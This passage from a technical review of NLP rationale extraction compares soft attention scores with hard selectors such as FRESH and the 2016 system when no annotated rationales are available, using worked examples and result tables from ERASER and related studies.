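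The sigmoid scores worked well on the recurrent networks of 2018 but less well on transformers. Bujel and colleagues trained a transformer to detect sentences that express uncertainty. In one example, it gave all 14 tokens a score of 0.99, although only "may" and "seems" signalled uncertainty. They explain that a transformer's layers spread information across all the tokens before it reaches the scoring layer, so the model can classify a sentence largely without scoring some tokens higher than others.

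Their remedy, weighted soft attention, raises each score to a power β before normalising:

aᵢ = sᵢ^β / Σ sₖ^β

Take the phrase "superb acting in this film", with invented scores:

| | superb | acting | in | this | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score s | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight with β = 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Weight with β = 2 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

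With β = 1, the scores add up to 1.8, so "superb" gets 0.9/1.8 = 0.50 and "acting" gets 0.6/1.8 = 0.33. With β = 2, the squares add up to 1.20, and "superb" gets 0.81/1.20 = 0.68. A cut-off of 0.5 on the scores selects "superb" and "acting" in both cases, because β doesn't change the scores.

The power β matters more in a longer text. In a 145-word review where the other 143 words each score 0.1, "superb" and "acting" together get only 9.5% of the weight with β = 1, but 45% with β = 2. The classifier then depends much more on those two words, so scoring them correctly does more to reduce the training loss.

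In the uncertainty task, the change raised token F1 from 8.45 to 67.28. The gains were small in two sets of essays by English learners, where the task was to find grammatical errors. F1 rose from 32.16 to 33.31 in one set and from 22.92 to 24.35 in the other, compared with 23.19 and 16.73 for random scores. Bujel and colleagues chose β = 2 from four values by comparing how well each one labelled tokens in the development data, so even this method used some annotations.

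### The argument and who makes it

The case for soft selection without gold rationales has five premises:

1. The document label is the only training signal.
2. A hard selector gets that signal through sampled masks, which make it noisy.
3. Soft weights get a gradient at every token.
4. The classifier keeps the full text, and so keeps its accuracy.
5. Soft scores only rank the words, so the choice of rationale length can wait.

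*Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents* (Antognini, Musat and Faltings, 2019) uses no annotated rationales and replaces the hard mask with a soft one, because it attributes ambiguous rationales and false correlations to the yes-or-no choice. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) also keeps its weights soft at inference. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, uses graded scores to preserve disagreement among annotators that a majority vote would hide, but this argument assumes that there are annotators.

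Jain and colleagues agree that training a hard selector jointly with its predictor is unstable, but they respond by using soft scores to make a hard selection. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) starts from the 2016 system and uses the selector's probability for each token as that token's rationale value.

There is no consensus for soft selection. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) assumes the training rationales are unknown and still learns a binary mask. Liu and colleagues (2025) and Dai and Goebel (2026) do the same.

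### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true by definition when there are no annotations, but it applies equally to hard and soft selection. The lack of annotations also limits what either can achieve. *Weakly- and Semi-supervised Evidence Extraction* (2020) accepts that document labels might be enough to find predictive words, but argues that finding evidence "requires some amount of strong supervision".

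Researchers can partly make up for this with assumptions. Rei and Søgaard assume that only some of the words in a text are relevant, and that a text with a negative label has no relevant words. They add two terms to the loss, where y is the label (0 or 1):

(lowest score − 0)² + (highest score − y)²

These assumptions suit error detection, since a correct sentence contains no errors. They fit sentiment less well, because a negative review has evidence of its own, so one has to look for positive and negative evidence separately.

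The complaint about noise is fair for REINFORCE, but that is only one way of training hard selectors, so it counts less against hard selection itself. Liu and colleagues, like Dai and Goebel, train their hard selectors with Gumbel-softmax, a smoother kind of sampling that lets a gradient through. Soft selection can also involve sampling. Antognini and colleagues use Gumbel-softmax to train their soft masks, and Zhang and Cai also draw random values in training.

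The claim about gradients is correct, and simple to check with the phrase "superb acting in this film". To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each word contributes a single number of evidence vᵢ: 4 for "superb", 1 for "acting" and 0 for the rest. With β = 1, the weighted average is c = 0.50 × 4 + 0.33 × 1 = 2.33, and a higher c means a more confident positive prediction. Differentiating the average with respect to one score gives

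∂c/∂sᵢ = (vᵢ − c) / Σ sₖ

This comes to +0.93 for "superb", −0.74 for "acting" and −1.30 for each of the other three words. One pass through the network gives an exact direction for all five scores, with no sampling. (*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* adds a theoretical argument for soft attention, based on convexity.)

However, the gradient for "acting" is negative even though the word is evidence for the correct label. If the review is positive, training raises the score of any word whose evidence is above the current average and lowers the others. It therefore tends to concentrate the weight on the strongest word rather than spread it over a complete rationale. The training signal also weakens once the classifier is confident. With cross-entropy loss and a sigmoid output, the chain rule multiplies each of these gradients by the probability that the classifier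 still gives to the wrong class, which is only 0.09 when c = 2.33.

ERASER supports the claim about accuracy, though not on every dataset. On film reviews, the soft classifier had an F1 of 0.970, against 0.920 for the 2016 hard system when trained on document labels alone. On e-SNLI, the scores were 0.960 and 0.903. But the two were almost equal on MultiRC (0.655 and 0.648), and the hard system scored higher on Evidence Inference (0.461 against 0.429). The comparison is rough, because DeYoung and colleagues couldn't run the BERT version of the hard system on the larger datasets. Access to the full text also has a drawback, since the classifier can use words that scored low.

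Ranking words by score postpones the choice of rationale length but doesn't remove it, and the cut-off can matter more than the ranking. Rei and Søgaard compared learned scores and gradients from the same network on the uncertainty task. The two rankings were not hugely different in mean average precision (87.86 for the learned scores and 80.38 for the gradients), but token F1 was 73.26 for the learned scores and only 16.18 for the gradients. Gradients have no natural cut-off, so Rei and Søgaard used a rule based on 1.5 standard deviations, and only 9% of the words it selected were correct.

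Bujel and colleagues used annotated development data to set the cut-offs for LIME and attention heads, and they acknowledge that this rules out both methods when there are no token labels. Learned sigmoid scores avoid this problem if 0.5 is a sensible cut-off, which depends on how training has set the scores.

### Long reviews with document labels only

The most direct test of learned soft scores on long texts comes from Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*. They trained on 1,200 film reviews that averaged 686 words. The standard transformers of the time read at most 512 tokens, so the researchers used Longformer, a transformer that handles longer texts by having each token attend to only some of the others. The models learned from document labels, and the researchers compared the selected words with human rationales. These are the results for evidence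 that a review is positive:

| Method | Token F1 | Precision | Recall | Document F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 5.46 | 3.72 | 10.24 | – |
| Longformer's own attention | 5.90 | 4.80 | 7.67 | 94.42 |
| Weighted soft attention | 6.89 | 3.58 | 92.39 | 93.41 |
| Ranked soft attention | 14.13 | 10.80 | 20.54 | 92.63 |
| Compositional soft attention | 25.46 | 17.66 | 45.85 | 91.85 |

Although the model with weighted soft attention classified the reviews well, its attention scored 6.89 on selecting words, slightly more than random scores. It selected nearly every word, as its recall of 92% shows, and selecting every word in every review would have scored about 7. It also ranked words no better than random scores did, with a mean average precision of 7.81 against 8.46, so a different cut-off wouldn't have helped.

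The document label can't determine the overall level of the scores, because the classifier uses only the normalised weights, which don't change if every score is multiplied by the same number. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give the same weights as 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects two words in the first case and none in the second. The two extra loss terms have to set the level, and they act only on the lowest and highest scores.

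Two scores make up 40% of the scores in a five-word phrase but only 0.3% of those in a 686-word review. Bujel and colleagues found that, on average, only 5% of tokens got this signal at any point in training, and they suspect that this is why most scores ended up close to 1. In one example, most words scored close to 1 even though the review was negative and contained no positive evidence.

Ranked soft attention extends the supervision to every token. It pushes the highest k% of token scores towards the document label and all the others towards 0, so in a positive review a limited share of the words should score close to 1. With this method, token F1 doubled to 14.13.

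In compositional soft attention, RoBERTa, a standard-length transformer, encodes each sentence separately, and ranked soft attention then combines the tokens of the whole review. Information can no longer spread between sentences before the scoring layer, so a token's high score has to reflect something in its own sentence. This raised token F1 to 25.46 and made training faster. The pattern was the same for negative evidence, where the three methods scored 8.34, 19.62 and 27.27.

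These are large improvements, but even the best model was wrong about more than four out of five words it selected. The researchers also set k from the share of text that annotators had marked. A user without annotations would have to guess k before training, which takes away much of the advantage of postponing the choice of length. Document F1 also fell, by only 1.6 points on the positive-evidence task but by 8 points on one set of learner essays, from 89.34 with weighted soft attention to 81.32 with the compositional version.

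### One soft mask for each aspect

Many reviews include ratings for several aspects, such as smell and taste, which give a model more to learn from than a single label. Antognini and colleagues train a model on all of these ratings together. For each word, the model divides a total probability of 1 among the aspects and an extra "irrelevant" category. In a beer review, "lemony" might get 0.8 for smell, 0.1 for taste and 0.1 for irrelevant. The model multiplies the word's embedding by 0.8 when it predicts the smell rating and by 0.1 when it predicts the taste rating. One penalty controls how many words are relevant overall, and another discourages switching between aspects from one word to the next. To produce a rationale, the model assigns each word to its most probable category, so it needs no separate cut-off.

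They tested the masks on the annotated beer reviews that Lei and colleagues had used, with the same measure of precision.

| System | Smell | Palate | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft multi-aspect mask | 96.6 | 81.7 | 96.7 |
| Hard selector of 2016 | 95.1 | 80.2 | 96.3 |
| Attention, one set of weights per aspect | 51.3 | 32.9 | 44.9 |

The soft mask beat the hard selector by a small margin, an average of 1.1 points. The result is more impressive because the hard selector needed a separate model for each aspect, trained on reviews chosen to reduce the correlation between ratings. The soft model learned all the aspects together from the original data, on which the hard selector did significantly worse. The soft model also lost less accuracy than the hard one. On hotel reviews, a classifier with no explanations had an average F1 of 90.30, the soft model 89.94 and the hard one 87.52.

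It isn't clear how much of this comes from softness. The soft model was trained on all the ratings together, while each hard model was trained on only one. Antognini and colleagues also kept the probabilities sharp, because they assumed that a word is relevant to only one or two aspects. The mask shrinks the embedding of an irrelevant word to almost zero, so in practice the method is close to hard selection. The attention model, which left the text whole, performed far worse than both.

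In *MARE*, Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2024) criticise methods that make aspects compete for each word. Antognini and colleagues themselves give the example of a hotel room that is "large, clean, and close to the beach", where "room" is relevant to three aspects. If a word's probabilities across aspects must add up to 1, "room" can't count as fully relevant to all three, and in the final rationale it normally belongs to only one.

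Jiang and colleagues built a hard selector that handles several aspects at once and lets a word belong to more than one. Without rationale labels, it reached an average token F1 of 88.8 on beer reviews, compared with 65.6 for the 2016 method. This is good evidence that explaining several aspects doesn't require soft masks, but it doesn't show that hard masks are better, because the model uses a pretrained transformer, they report no direct comparison with the soft multi-aspect mask, and they set the target length close to that of the gold rationales.

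### Keeping the weights soft to the end

Some uses of a rationale don't need a definite list of words. Zhang and Cai want to estimate the effect of a medical treatment from hospital records. Doctors' notes may mention conditions, such as sepsis, that influence both the treatment and the outcome, and the analysis has to adjust for them. But feeding in the whole note can make treated and untreated patients look so different that the estimates become unstable. The model therefore learns, without annotated rationales, to weight the words of each note while it predicts the treatment and the outcome. It samples nearly binary masks during training and uses the continuous weights afterwards.

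To find out whether a cut-off would have changed the results, the researchers tested five cut-off rules on real notes with simulated treatments and outcomes, so that they knew the true effect. The rules kept between 9 and 50 tokens out of an average of 263. With one standard estimator, the average error was 0.249 with soft weights and between 0.245 and 0.255 with the five rules. The choice hardly mattered because the weights were already concentrated. About six tokens held half of the total weight, and the top ten held 85.5%. A penalty in the training objective had pushed scores towards 0 or 1.

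This result is reassuring, and a user without gold rationales can run the same check by applying several cut-offs and seeing whether the conclusion changes. However, the check tests whether the estimates are stable, and stable estimates could still rest on the wrong words. In this experiment the researchers could also check the words, because they had chosen the keywords that drove the simulation. The model ranked those keywords close to the top.

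The method did worse when the relevant information was spread over the whole note. Zhang and Cai simulated this case, and selection raised the average error of another estimator from 0.134 to 0.288. When the information was in 43 words, selection reduced the error from 0.258 to 0.172.

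## The combined approach: score softly, then select

A classifier can combine soft and hard selection when no gold rationales exist. Soft scores, learned from document labels alone, identify promising words, and a hard mask then restricts the predictor to those words. Jain and colleagues' 2020 system, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), works this way. It suits unannotated data well, except that someone has to choose the rationale length, which researchers have usually taken from human annotations.

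### FRESH step by step

FRESH trains its networks one after the other:

1. Train a support model, a BERT classifier that reads the full text, on the document labels.
2. Use the support model to give every token a soft score. Jain and colleagues tried attention weights and gradients.
3. Cut the scores into a yes-or-no mask and keep only the selected tokens. The result is a new dataset of short extracts, each with the label of the text it came from.
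4. Train a second BERT classifier, the predictor, on the extracts alone.

A new text follows the same route. The support model scores it, the cut-off picks the words, and the predictor classifies the extract.

No step samples a mask, so FRESH doesn't need REINFORCE. It doesn't need a gradient through the cut-off either, because the predictor sends no training signal back to the support model. The drawback is that the selection can't improve in response to the predictor's mistakes, as it does in the 2016 system. (A2R, a system from 2021, trains a soft and a hard predictor side by side instead.)

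In step 3, FRESH can also train a separate extractor to reproduce the masks. Training one didn't improve results, so a user without human rationales can select tokens directly from the scores. The extractor is useful when some human rationales exist, because it can also learn from those. Adding human rationales helped slightly on Evidence Inference but not on MultiRC.

Changing the rationale length requires repeating only steps 3 and 4. With the 2016 system, Jain and colleagues had to search for new penalty settings at each length. FRESH's predictor performed nearly as well as a full-text classifier on some datasets, including film reviews.

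### Why the scores need not be faithful

Suppose the support model classifies a review as positive because of the word "but", while its attention is highest on "superb". The attention scores then give a wrong explanation of the support model's prediction. But if FRESH passes only "superb" to the predictor, and the predictor outputs "positive", then that word is the only text it used. The rationale is therefore faithful to the predictor, which makes the final decision.

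By the same argument, random scores would also produce faithful rationales, but mostly useless ones, and the predictor's accuracy would suffer. A user can therefore compare scoring methods by the accuracy of the resulting predictors, which requires only document labels.

The choice of scoring method can greatly affect the predictor's performance. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, ran FRESH with five scoring methods. When the predictor saw only 2% of each IMDB film review, its F1 was 87.9 with attention weights multiplied by their gradients, but 59.8 with word embeddings multiplied by their gradients.

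They also checked whether a scoring method's sufficiency and comprehensiveness could predict how well FRESH would do with it, and concluded that these metrics could not. Only 4 of 36 rank correlations were statistically significant. This was a weak test, since each correlation compared just five methods and only near-perfect agreement could reach significance. But the correlations ranged from −0.67 to 0.97, so it is safer to train the predictor and measure its accuracy.

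### Why those words?

FRESH shows which words the predictor read, but not why the support model scored them highly. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that this gap can make a faithful rationale useless. In their example, a review of a book holder praises its sturdiness but complains about the price. A hypothetical system highlights only the word "nice" and predicts that the review is positive. The predictor did rely on "nice", but the selector must have weighed the good points against the bad ones before choosing it. A user couldn't learn from the rationale whether sturdiness mattered.

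To test whether masks carry hidden information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict each system's decisions from the mask alone, without any words. For FRESH, it scored 54.2% on IMDB reviews, where guessing would score 50%, and 35.4% on news articles with four possible topics, where guessing would score 25%. The masks of the 2016 system carried more of this information, and the classifier scored 69.1% and 41.4% on them.

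Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that these results don't prove that the predictor uses the hidden information. FRESH's predictor probably can't use all of it, because it receives the extract as a separate text, without the words' original positions. The extract still includes punctuation, but on the news articles this was a small leak at most. A classifier that received only the length of the extract and counts of its punctuation marks and capital letters predicted FRESH's decisions with 43.3% accuracy, compared with 41.4% for the same counts from the full text.

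Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order of selection and classification. The classifier first decides from the full text, then a selector picks some words, and the classifier must reach the same decision from those words alone. This preserves full-text accuracy and guarantees that the selected words support the decision. Unlike selecting first, it can't guarantee that words outside the rationale had no effect on the original decision.

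### Four ways to cut the scores

The cut-off in step 3 can change the rationale even when the scores stay the same. Take a positive five-word review, "superb acting despite dull plot", with these invented scores:

| superb | acting | despite | dull | plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Four common rules give four different rationales:

| Rule | Setting | Rationale |
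|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | scores of at least 0.35 | "superb" |
| Top-k | the 2 highest scores | "superb", "dull" |
| Best contiguous span | the 2 neighbouring words with the highest total | "superb acting" |
| Cumulative weight | the highest scores that together reach 80% of the total | "superb", "dull", "acting" |

The best span is "superb acting" because its total of 0.55 is higher than the 0.40 for "dull plot". Under the cumulative rule, "superb" and "dull" total only 0.70, so the rule adds "acting", which brings the total to 0.85.

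A fixed threshold works badly with attention weights because they add up to 1 in every text. A threshold of 0.35 can select at most two words, and it may select none in a 700-word review, where the average weight is 0.0014. A fixed threshold makes more sense for scores that don't have to add up to 1, such as the sigmoid scores of Rei and Søgaard.

Top-k gives predictable lengths, especially when k is a percentage of the text, but it takes the same share from a review that states its verdict once as from one that repeats it in every paragraph. A contiguous span is easier to read, but it can't combine evidence from two places and may include filler. The cumulative rule selects few words when the weight is concentrated and many when it is spread out. If all the words had equal weight, it would keep 80% of them. It also requires non-negative scores, which rules out some gradient methods.

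A system can also set one budget for the whole dataset, so that texts with more high-scoring words get longer rationales. Jain and colleagues tried this with a guaranteed minimum for each text. They report no significant difference, which is true of their top-k results, but with contiguous spans the shared budget lowered F1 by 2.6 to 4.3 points on news articles and by about 2 points on film reviews.

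### Where the length usually comes from

All four rules need a number, and in published experiments researchers often take it from human rationales. Jain and colleagues based FRESH's rationale length on human rationales where they had them, and DeYoung and colleagues did the same when they tested soft scores in ERASER.

For film reviews, the 30% that FRESH used must have come from the test set. Human rationales cover 9% of the text in the training set, 7% in the development set and 31% in the test set, where annotators had marked the evidence more fully. In a test review of average length, 30% is about 240 tokens. Applying the same rounding rule to the training annotations would have given 10%, or about 80 tokens.

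Newer methods have not solved this problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* still sets the share of selected text in advance. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, use annotations, though less obviously. They train a BERT classifier on labelled film reviews, then run a separate search for each review to find a soft mask, which blends each word with a blank padding token. The search favours masks whose visible text still supports the class and whose hidden text doesn't. It also favours hiding more text and giving neighbouring words similar scores.

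None of this requires human rationales, and Brinner and Zarrieß chose the search settings by looking at how coherent the results were. However, they do use human rationales to produce a yes-or-no rationale. They fit a regression model on the human rationales for the other test reviews, and it predicts how many of the top-scoring words to keep from the share of words in the review that score above 0.1.

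Brinner and Zarrieß gave every method they compared the same help, so the comparison is still informative. Their own method had the highest token F1, at 0.473. But a user with no annotations couldn't fit the regression model, so they shouldn't expect the same score.

### Choosing a length without gold rationales

One substitute is classification performance. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a hard selector that extracts rationales of any requested length. They trained it at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the text and kept the version that classified best. The best length was 50% on three of the five ERASER datasets, 40% on one and 30% on one. Since 50% was the longest option, this method seems to favour long rationales. A user could instead choose the shortest length that comes within, say, one point of the best accuracy.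 This would be easy with FRESH, because each new length requires only a new cutoff and a new predictor.

Another option is to have people guess the label from rationales of different lengths. Shen and colleagues did this with 110 workers and 100 film reviews that their model had classified correctly. They showed the workers rationales at the five lengths, along with random selections of the same lengths, and never showed anyone the same review twice.

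When people saw only 10% of a review, they guessed its label correctly 61% of the time from the model's rationales and 63% of the time from random text. Longer rationales worked better. At 40%, people's F1 was 0.80 for negative reviews and 0.81 for positive ones, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for random text. The improvement began to level off around 40%, above the 10 to 30% used in most earlier work on these reviews. The results suggest that a classifier can manage with a rationale that is too short to help a person. The study covered only one model and one dataset, so 40% isn't a general recommendation.

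### A separate choice for each text

Some texts need longer rationales than others, so using one length for a whole dataset is crude. In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) choose the length separately for each text, without using its gold rationale. They start with a trained classifier and a set of soft scores. They remove the highest-scoring word, then the top two, and so on up to a limit, each time measuring how much the classifier's probabilities differ from those for the full text. The rationale is the set of words whose removal causes the largest change.

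Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for the five-word review. Removing "superb" lowers it to 0.40. Removing "dull" as well raises it to 0.55, because "dull" was evidence against the label. Removing "acting" too lowers it to 0.50. The first removal changes the probability most, so the rationale is "superb" alone.

The researchers can use the same test to choose the scoring method. They extract one rationale with each of six methods, including attention, LIME and several based on gradients, and keep the rationale whose removal changes the output most. They can choose between top-k words and a contiguous span in the same way.

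They tested this on sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), news articles (AG News), Evidence Inference abstracts and MultiRC. For each measure, the table compares the best fixed combination of scoring method, length and type with a combination chosen separately for each text. Both measures are normalised to run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both, including sufficiency.

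| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, per text | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AG News | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| MultiRC | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness improved on all four datasets, partly because the method picks the words whose removal changes the output most, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency, which the method doesn't optimise, fell on all four, by almost half on Evidence Inference. Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute lower sufficiency to the shorter rationales. Average length fell from 20% to about 16% on SST and AG News, from 20% to 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to 7% on Evidence Inference.

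Most of the improvement came from choosing the scoring method. With top-k words on MultiRC, the best fixed setting had a comprehensiveness of 0.42. Choosing only the length for each text raised this to 0.46, while choosing only the scoring method raised it to 0.59. This matters for unannotated data, because it is hard to tell in advance which scoring method will work best.

The method still needs an upper limit on length, and Chrysostomou and Aletras used FRESH's fixed lengths. For Evidence Inference and MultiRC, those lengths came from human rationales, so annotations still influenced the results. The limit can also be too tight. In the sentence "It's just incredibly dull", selection at a fixed length of 20% kept only "incredibly", while the per-text method with a limit of 40% kept "incredibly dull". When the researchers doubled the limit, their rationales were still more comprehensive than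 fixed-length ones.

The longer 2021 version of *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* reports that stopping the search once the output no longer changed much was too early on long texts and missed necessary information. Searching to the limit is slow because the classifier has to run once for each candidate length. Testing a new length at every 2% of the text, instead of at every token, made the search seven times faster on the long texts.

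These rationales explain a classifier that reads the full text, so they lack FRESH's guarantee. One could use them in step 3 of FRESH and train a predictor on the result, but Chrysostomou and Aletras left such systems out of their comparison.

### Whether people can use FRESH's rationales

Jain and colleagues also asked people to guess the labels of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC examples from the extracts. Three workers saw each extract and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. Accuracy is the share of texts where the majority guessed correctly.

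| Source of the rationale | Film reviews: accuracy | Film reviews: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.99 | 3.82 | 0.87 | 4.16 |
| FRESH, contiguous span | 0.92 | 3.88 | 0.69 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, separate words | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.65 | 2.50 |
| 2016 system, contiguous span | 0.88 | 4.17 | 0.57 | 3.63 |
| 2016 system, separate words | 0.84 | 2.90 | 0.66 | 2.19 |
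| Random contiguous span | 0.84 | 3.80 | 0.65 | 3.49 |
| Random separate words | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.58 | 2.39 |

On film reviews, FRESH's contiguous spans led to 92% accuracy, compared with 88% for the 2016 system and 84% for random spans. With only 100 reviews, the lead over the 2016 system amounts to four reviews and could easily be due to chance. Random spans did so well because they were long, and a reader who sees 30% of a film review, or about 240 tokens in a row, will usually find an opinion. Separate words are a harder test of the scores, and FRESH led random selection there by 22 points (87% against 65%). The support model's scores therefore picked out useful words, although the model had learned from document labels alone.

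The MultiRC results are much weaker. FRESH's spans led to 69% accuracy, only four points above random spans and 18 points below human rationales. The 2016 system's spans led to 57%, about the score from always giving the more common answer. In MultiRC, the answer often depends on several sentences, and a single span may not include them all. But FRESH's separate words did no better, at 65%, so the choice of cut-off rule doesn't fully explain the gap.

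## How hard selectors perform with and without annotated rationales

On beer reviews, the 2016 hard selector of Lei and colleagues found the right passages without annotated rationales. It did much worse on the more varied texts in ERASER, where DeYoung and colleagues trained it on document labels alone and it missed every annotated word on five of the seven datasets. Later versions avoid complete failure, but on some tasks their selections are barely better than random. Annotated rationales greatly improve selection, and in a related type of system about 100 annotated texts were enough to help.

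### The 2016 system on seven datasets

DeYoung and colleagues trained two versions of the system on each dataset, one using only document labels and one also using gold rationales, through an extra loss term that penalises selections that differ from them. The last column gives the approximate token F1 of a system that selects every word, calculated from the share of the text that annotators marked.

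| Dataset | Token F1, no rationale labels | Token F1, with rationale labels | Classification, no rationale labels | Classification, with rationale labels | Token F1 if every word is selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.03 |
| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.380 | 0.381 | 0.12 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.920 | 0.914 | 0.47 |
| FEVER | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.33 |
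| MultiRC | 0.000 | 0.456 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.30 |
| CoS-E | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.476 | 0.477 | 0.42 |
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | 0.903 | 0.917 | 0.43 |

An F1 of exactly zero over a whole test set almost certainly means the selector picked no words. DeYoung and colleagues mark the zeros for MultiRC and CoS-E as cases where REINFORCE-style training degenerated, but they do not explain the zeros on Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER.

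Even the two scores above zero are lower than the score for selecting every word, which would be useless as a rationale. On film reviews, the overlap F1 was 0.012, so the selected words almost never matched a phrase an annotator had marked.

Gold rationales helped on FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI, but the selector beat the score for selecting all the text only on MultiRC and e-SNLI. On film reviews, token F1 fell slightly while overlap F1 rose from 0.012 to 0.124. The selector apparently learned to pick phrases but picked too few. This is plausible because annotators marked a much larger share of the text in the test set than in the training set.

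Gold rationales made no difference on Evidence Inference and BoolQ. The Evidence Inference annotations were usable, since a pipeline of two BERT models trained on them reached a token F1 of 0.468. That pipeline classifies one sentence at a time, whereas the 2016 system classifies each of about 4,800 tokens separately, and only 1.3% of those tokens are gold. A selector can fit such labels fairly well by selecting no tokens. The pipeline also did poorly on BoolQ, with a token F1 of 0.134.

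Classification scores hardly differed between the two versions, by at most 0.014 (on e-SNLI). On MultiRC, the predictor did almost as well with an empty rationale as ERASER's soft classifier did with the whole passage. The predictor could probably guess from the question and the proposed answer, which were also in the input.

The near-tie between hard and soft selection on MultiRC is therefore weak evidence for either method, because neither classifier gained much from the passage. Without gold rationales, the main measure is classification performance, which would have looked normal even while the selector was choosing nothing. The problem would still be easy to notice by looking at the rationales, since they would be empty.

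### The comparison with FRESH at equal length

Jain and colleagues compared FRESH with two hard selectors, the 2016 system and the 2019 system of Bastings and colleagues, which replaces REINFORCE with smoother sampling. No system received rationale labels, and every predictor used the same share of the text. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. In each pair, the first number is for a contiguous span and the second is for separate words.

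| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients | 2016 system | Bastings system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| AG News | 20% | 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.72 |
| Evidence Inference | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.50 |
| Movie Reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.87 | – |
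| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.44 |

An SST sentence has 17 tokens on average, so the predictor sees about three of them. Using attention scores to pick the tokens, FRESH reached an F1 of 0.81, seven points above the best result of the 2016 system. On AG News the two systems scored about the same (0.91 and 0.92), perhaps because many different words indicate whether an article is about sport or business. FRESH's largest lead was 15 points, on Evidence Inference.

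FRESH's lead over the 2016 system depends on where its scores come from. With gradient scores, it did slightly worse on SST and clearly worse on AG News.

These figures measure how well a predictor can classify from the selected words, not how well those words match human choices, so they aren't directly comparable with ERASER's results.

### Failed runs and the cost of tuning

The averages don't show how widely scores varied between training runs. Jain and colleagues trained FRESH and the 2016 system with five random seeds, which set the starting values and the random draws. On SST, with rationales made of separate words, the 2016 system's runs ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. A score of 0.47 is about what guessing would give on a task with two balanced classes. On film reviews, the 2016 system ranged from 0.80 to 0.91. FRESH also varied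 on Evidence Inference, where its contiguous version with attention ranged from 0.59 to 0.73.

The best SST run of the 2016 system was better than any FRESH run with attention. Someone who can train the system several times could therefore keep the run that classifies held-out texts best, which requires no gold rationales. An average over seeds estimates the result of a single run, so it understates how well the method would work for such a user.

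The Bastings system's scores on AG News with contiguous spans ranged from 0.18 to 0.78 across runs, but the reported average is 0.77. If there were five runs, as for the other systems, the average could be at most (4 × 0.78 + 0.18) / 5 = 0.66. The reported average may be a median, or it may exclude failed runs. Either way, users of that system should expect an occasional run that learns almost nothing.

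Tuning the 2016 system adds work. Jain and colleagues tried 20 combinations of penalties, drawing the length penalty from a range of 0.01 to 1 and the phrase penalty from four values. They kept the combination with the best classification score on development data. FRESH has no such penalties to tune, but it requires training at least two networks.

In many of the 20 trials, the selector didn't settle near the requested length. It kept either the whole text or nothing. Both outcomes are easy for training to reach, because keeping everything gives the predictor all the information it could want, and keeping nothing avoids the length penalty entirely. A noisy training signal makes it harder to find something in between. (The selector and predictor can also lock each other into a poor choice.)

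Researchers were still having similar trouble in 2025. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß report that strengthening the usual penalty on broken phrases quickly produced selectors that chose all the words or none. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* aims to fix what it calls "severe rationalization degeneration" in selectors built on pretrained models.

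### Reasons to doubt the 2020 comparisons

The results so far look bad for hard selection without annotations, but they come from a few implementations with several handicaps.

Document length can't fully explain the zeros in ERASER. The two datasets where even gold rationales didn't help, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, do have by far the longest texts. However, the system scored zero on CoS-E, where texts average 28 tokens, but not on film reviews, which average 774.

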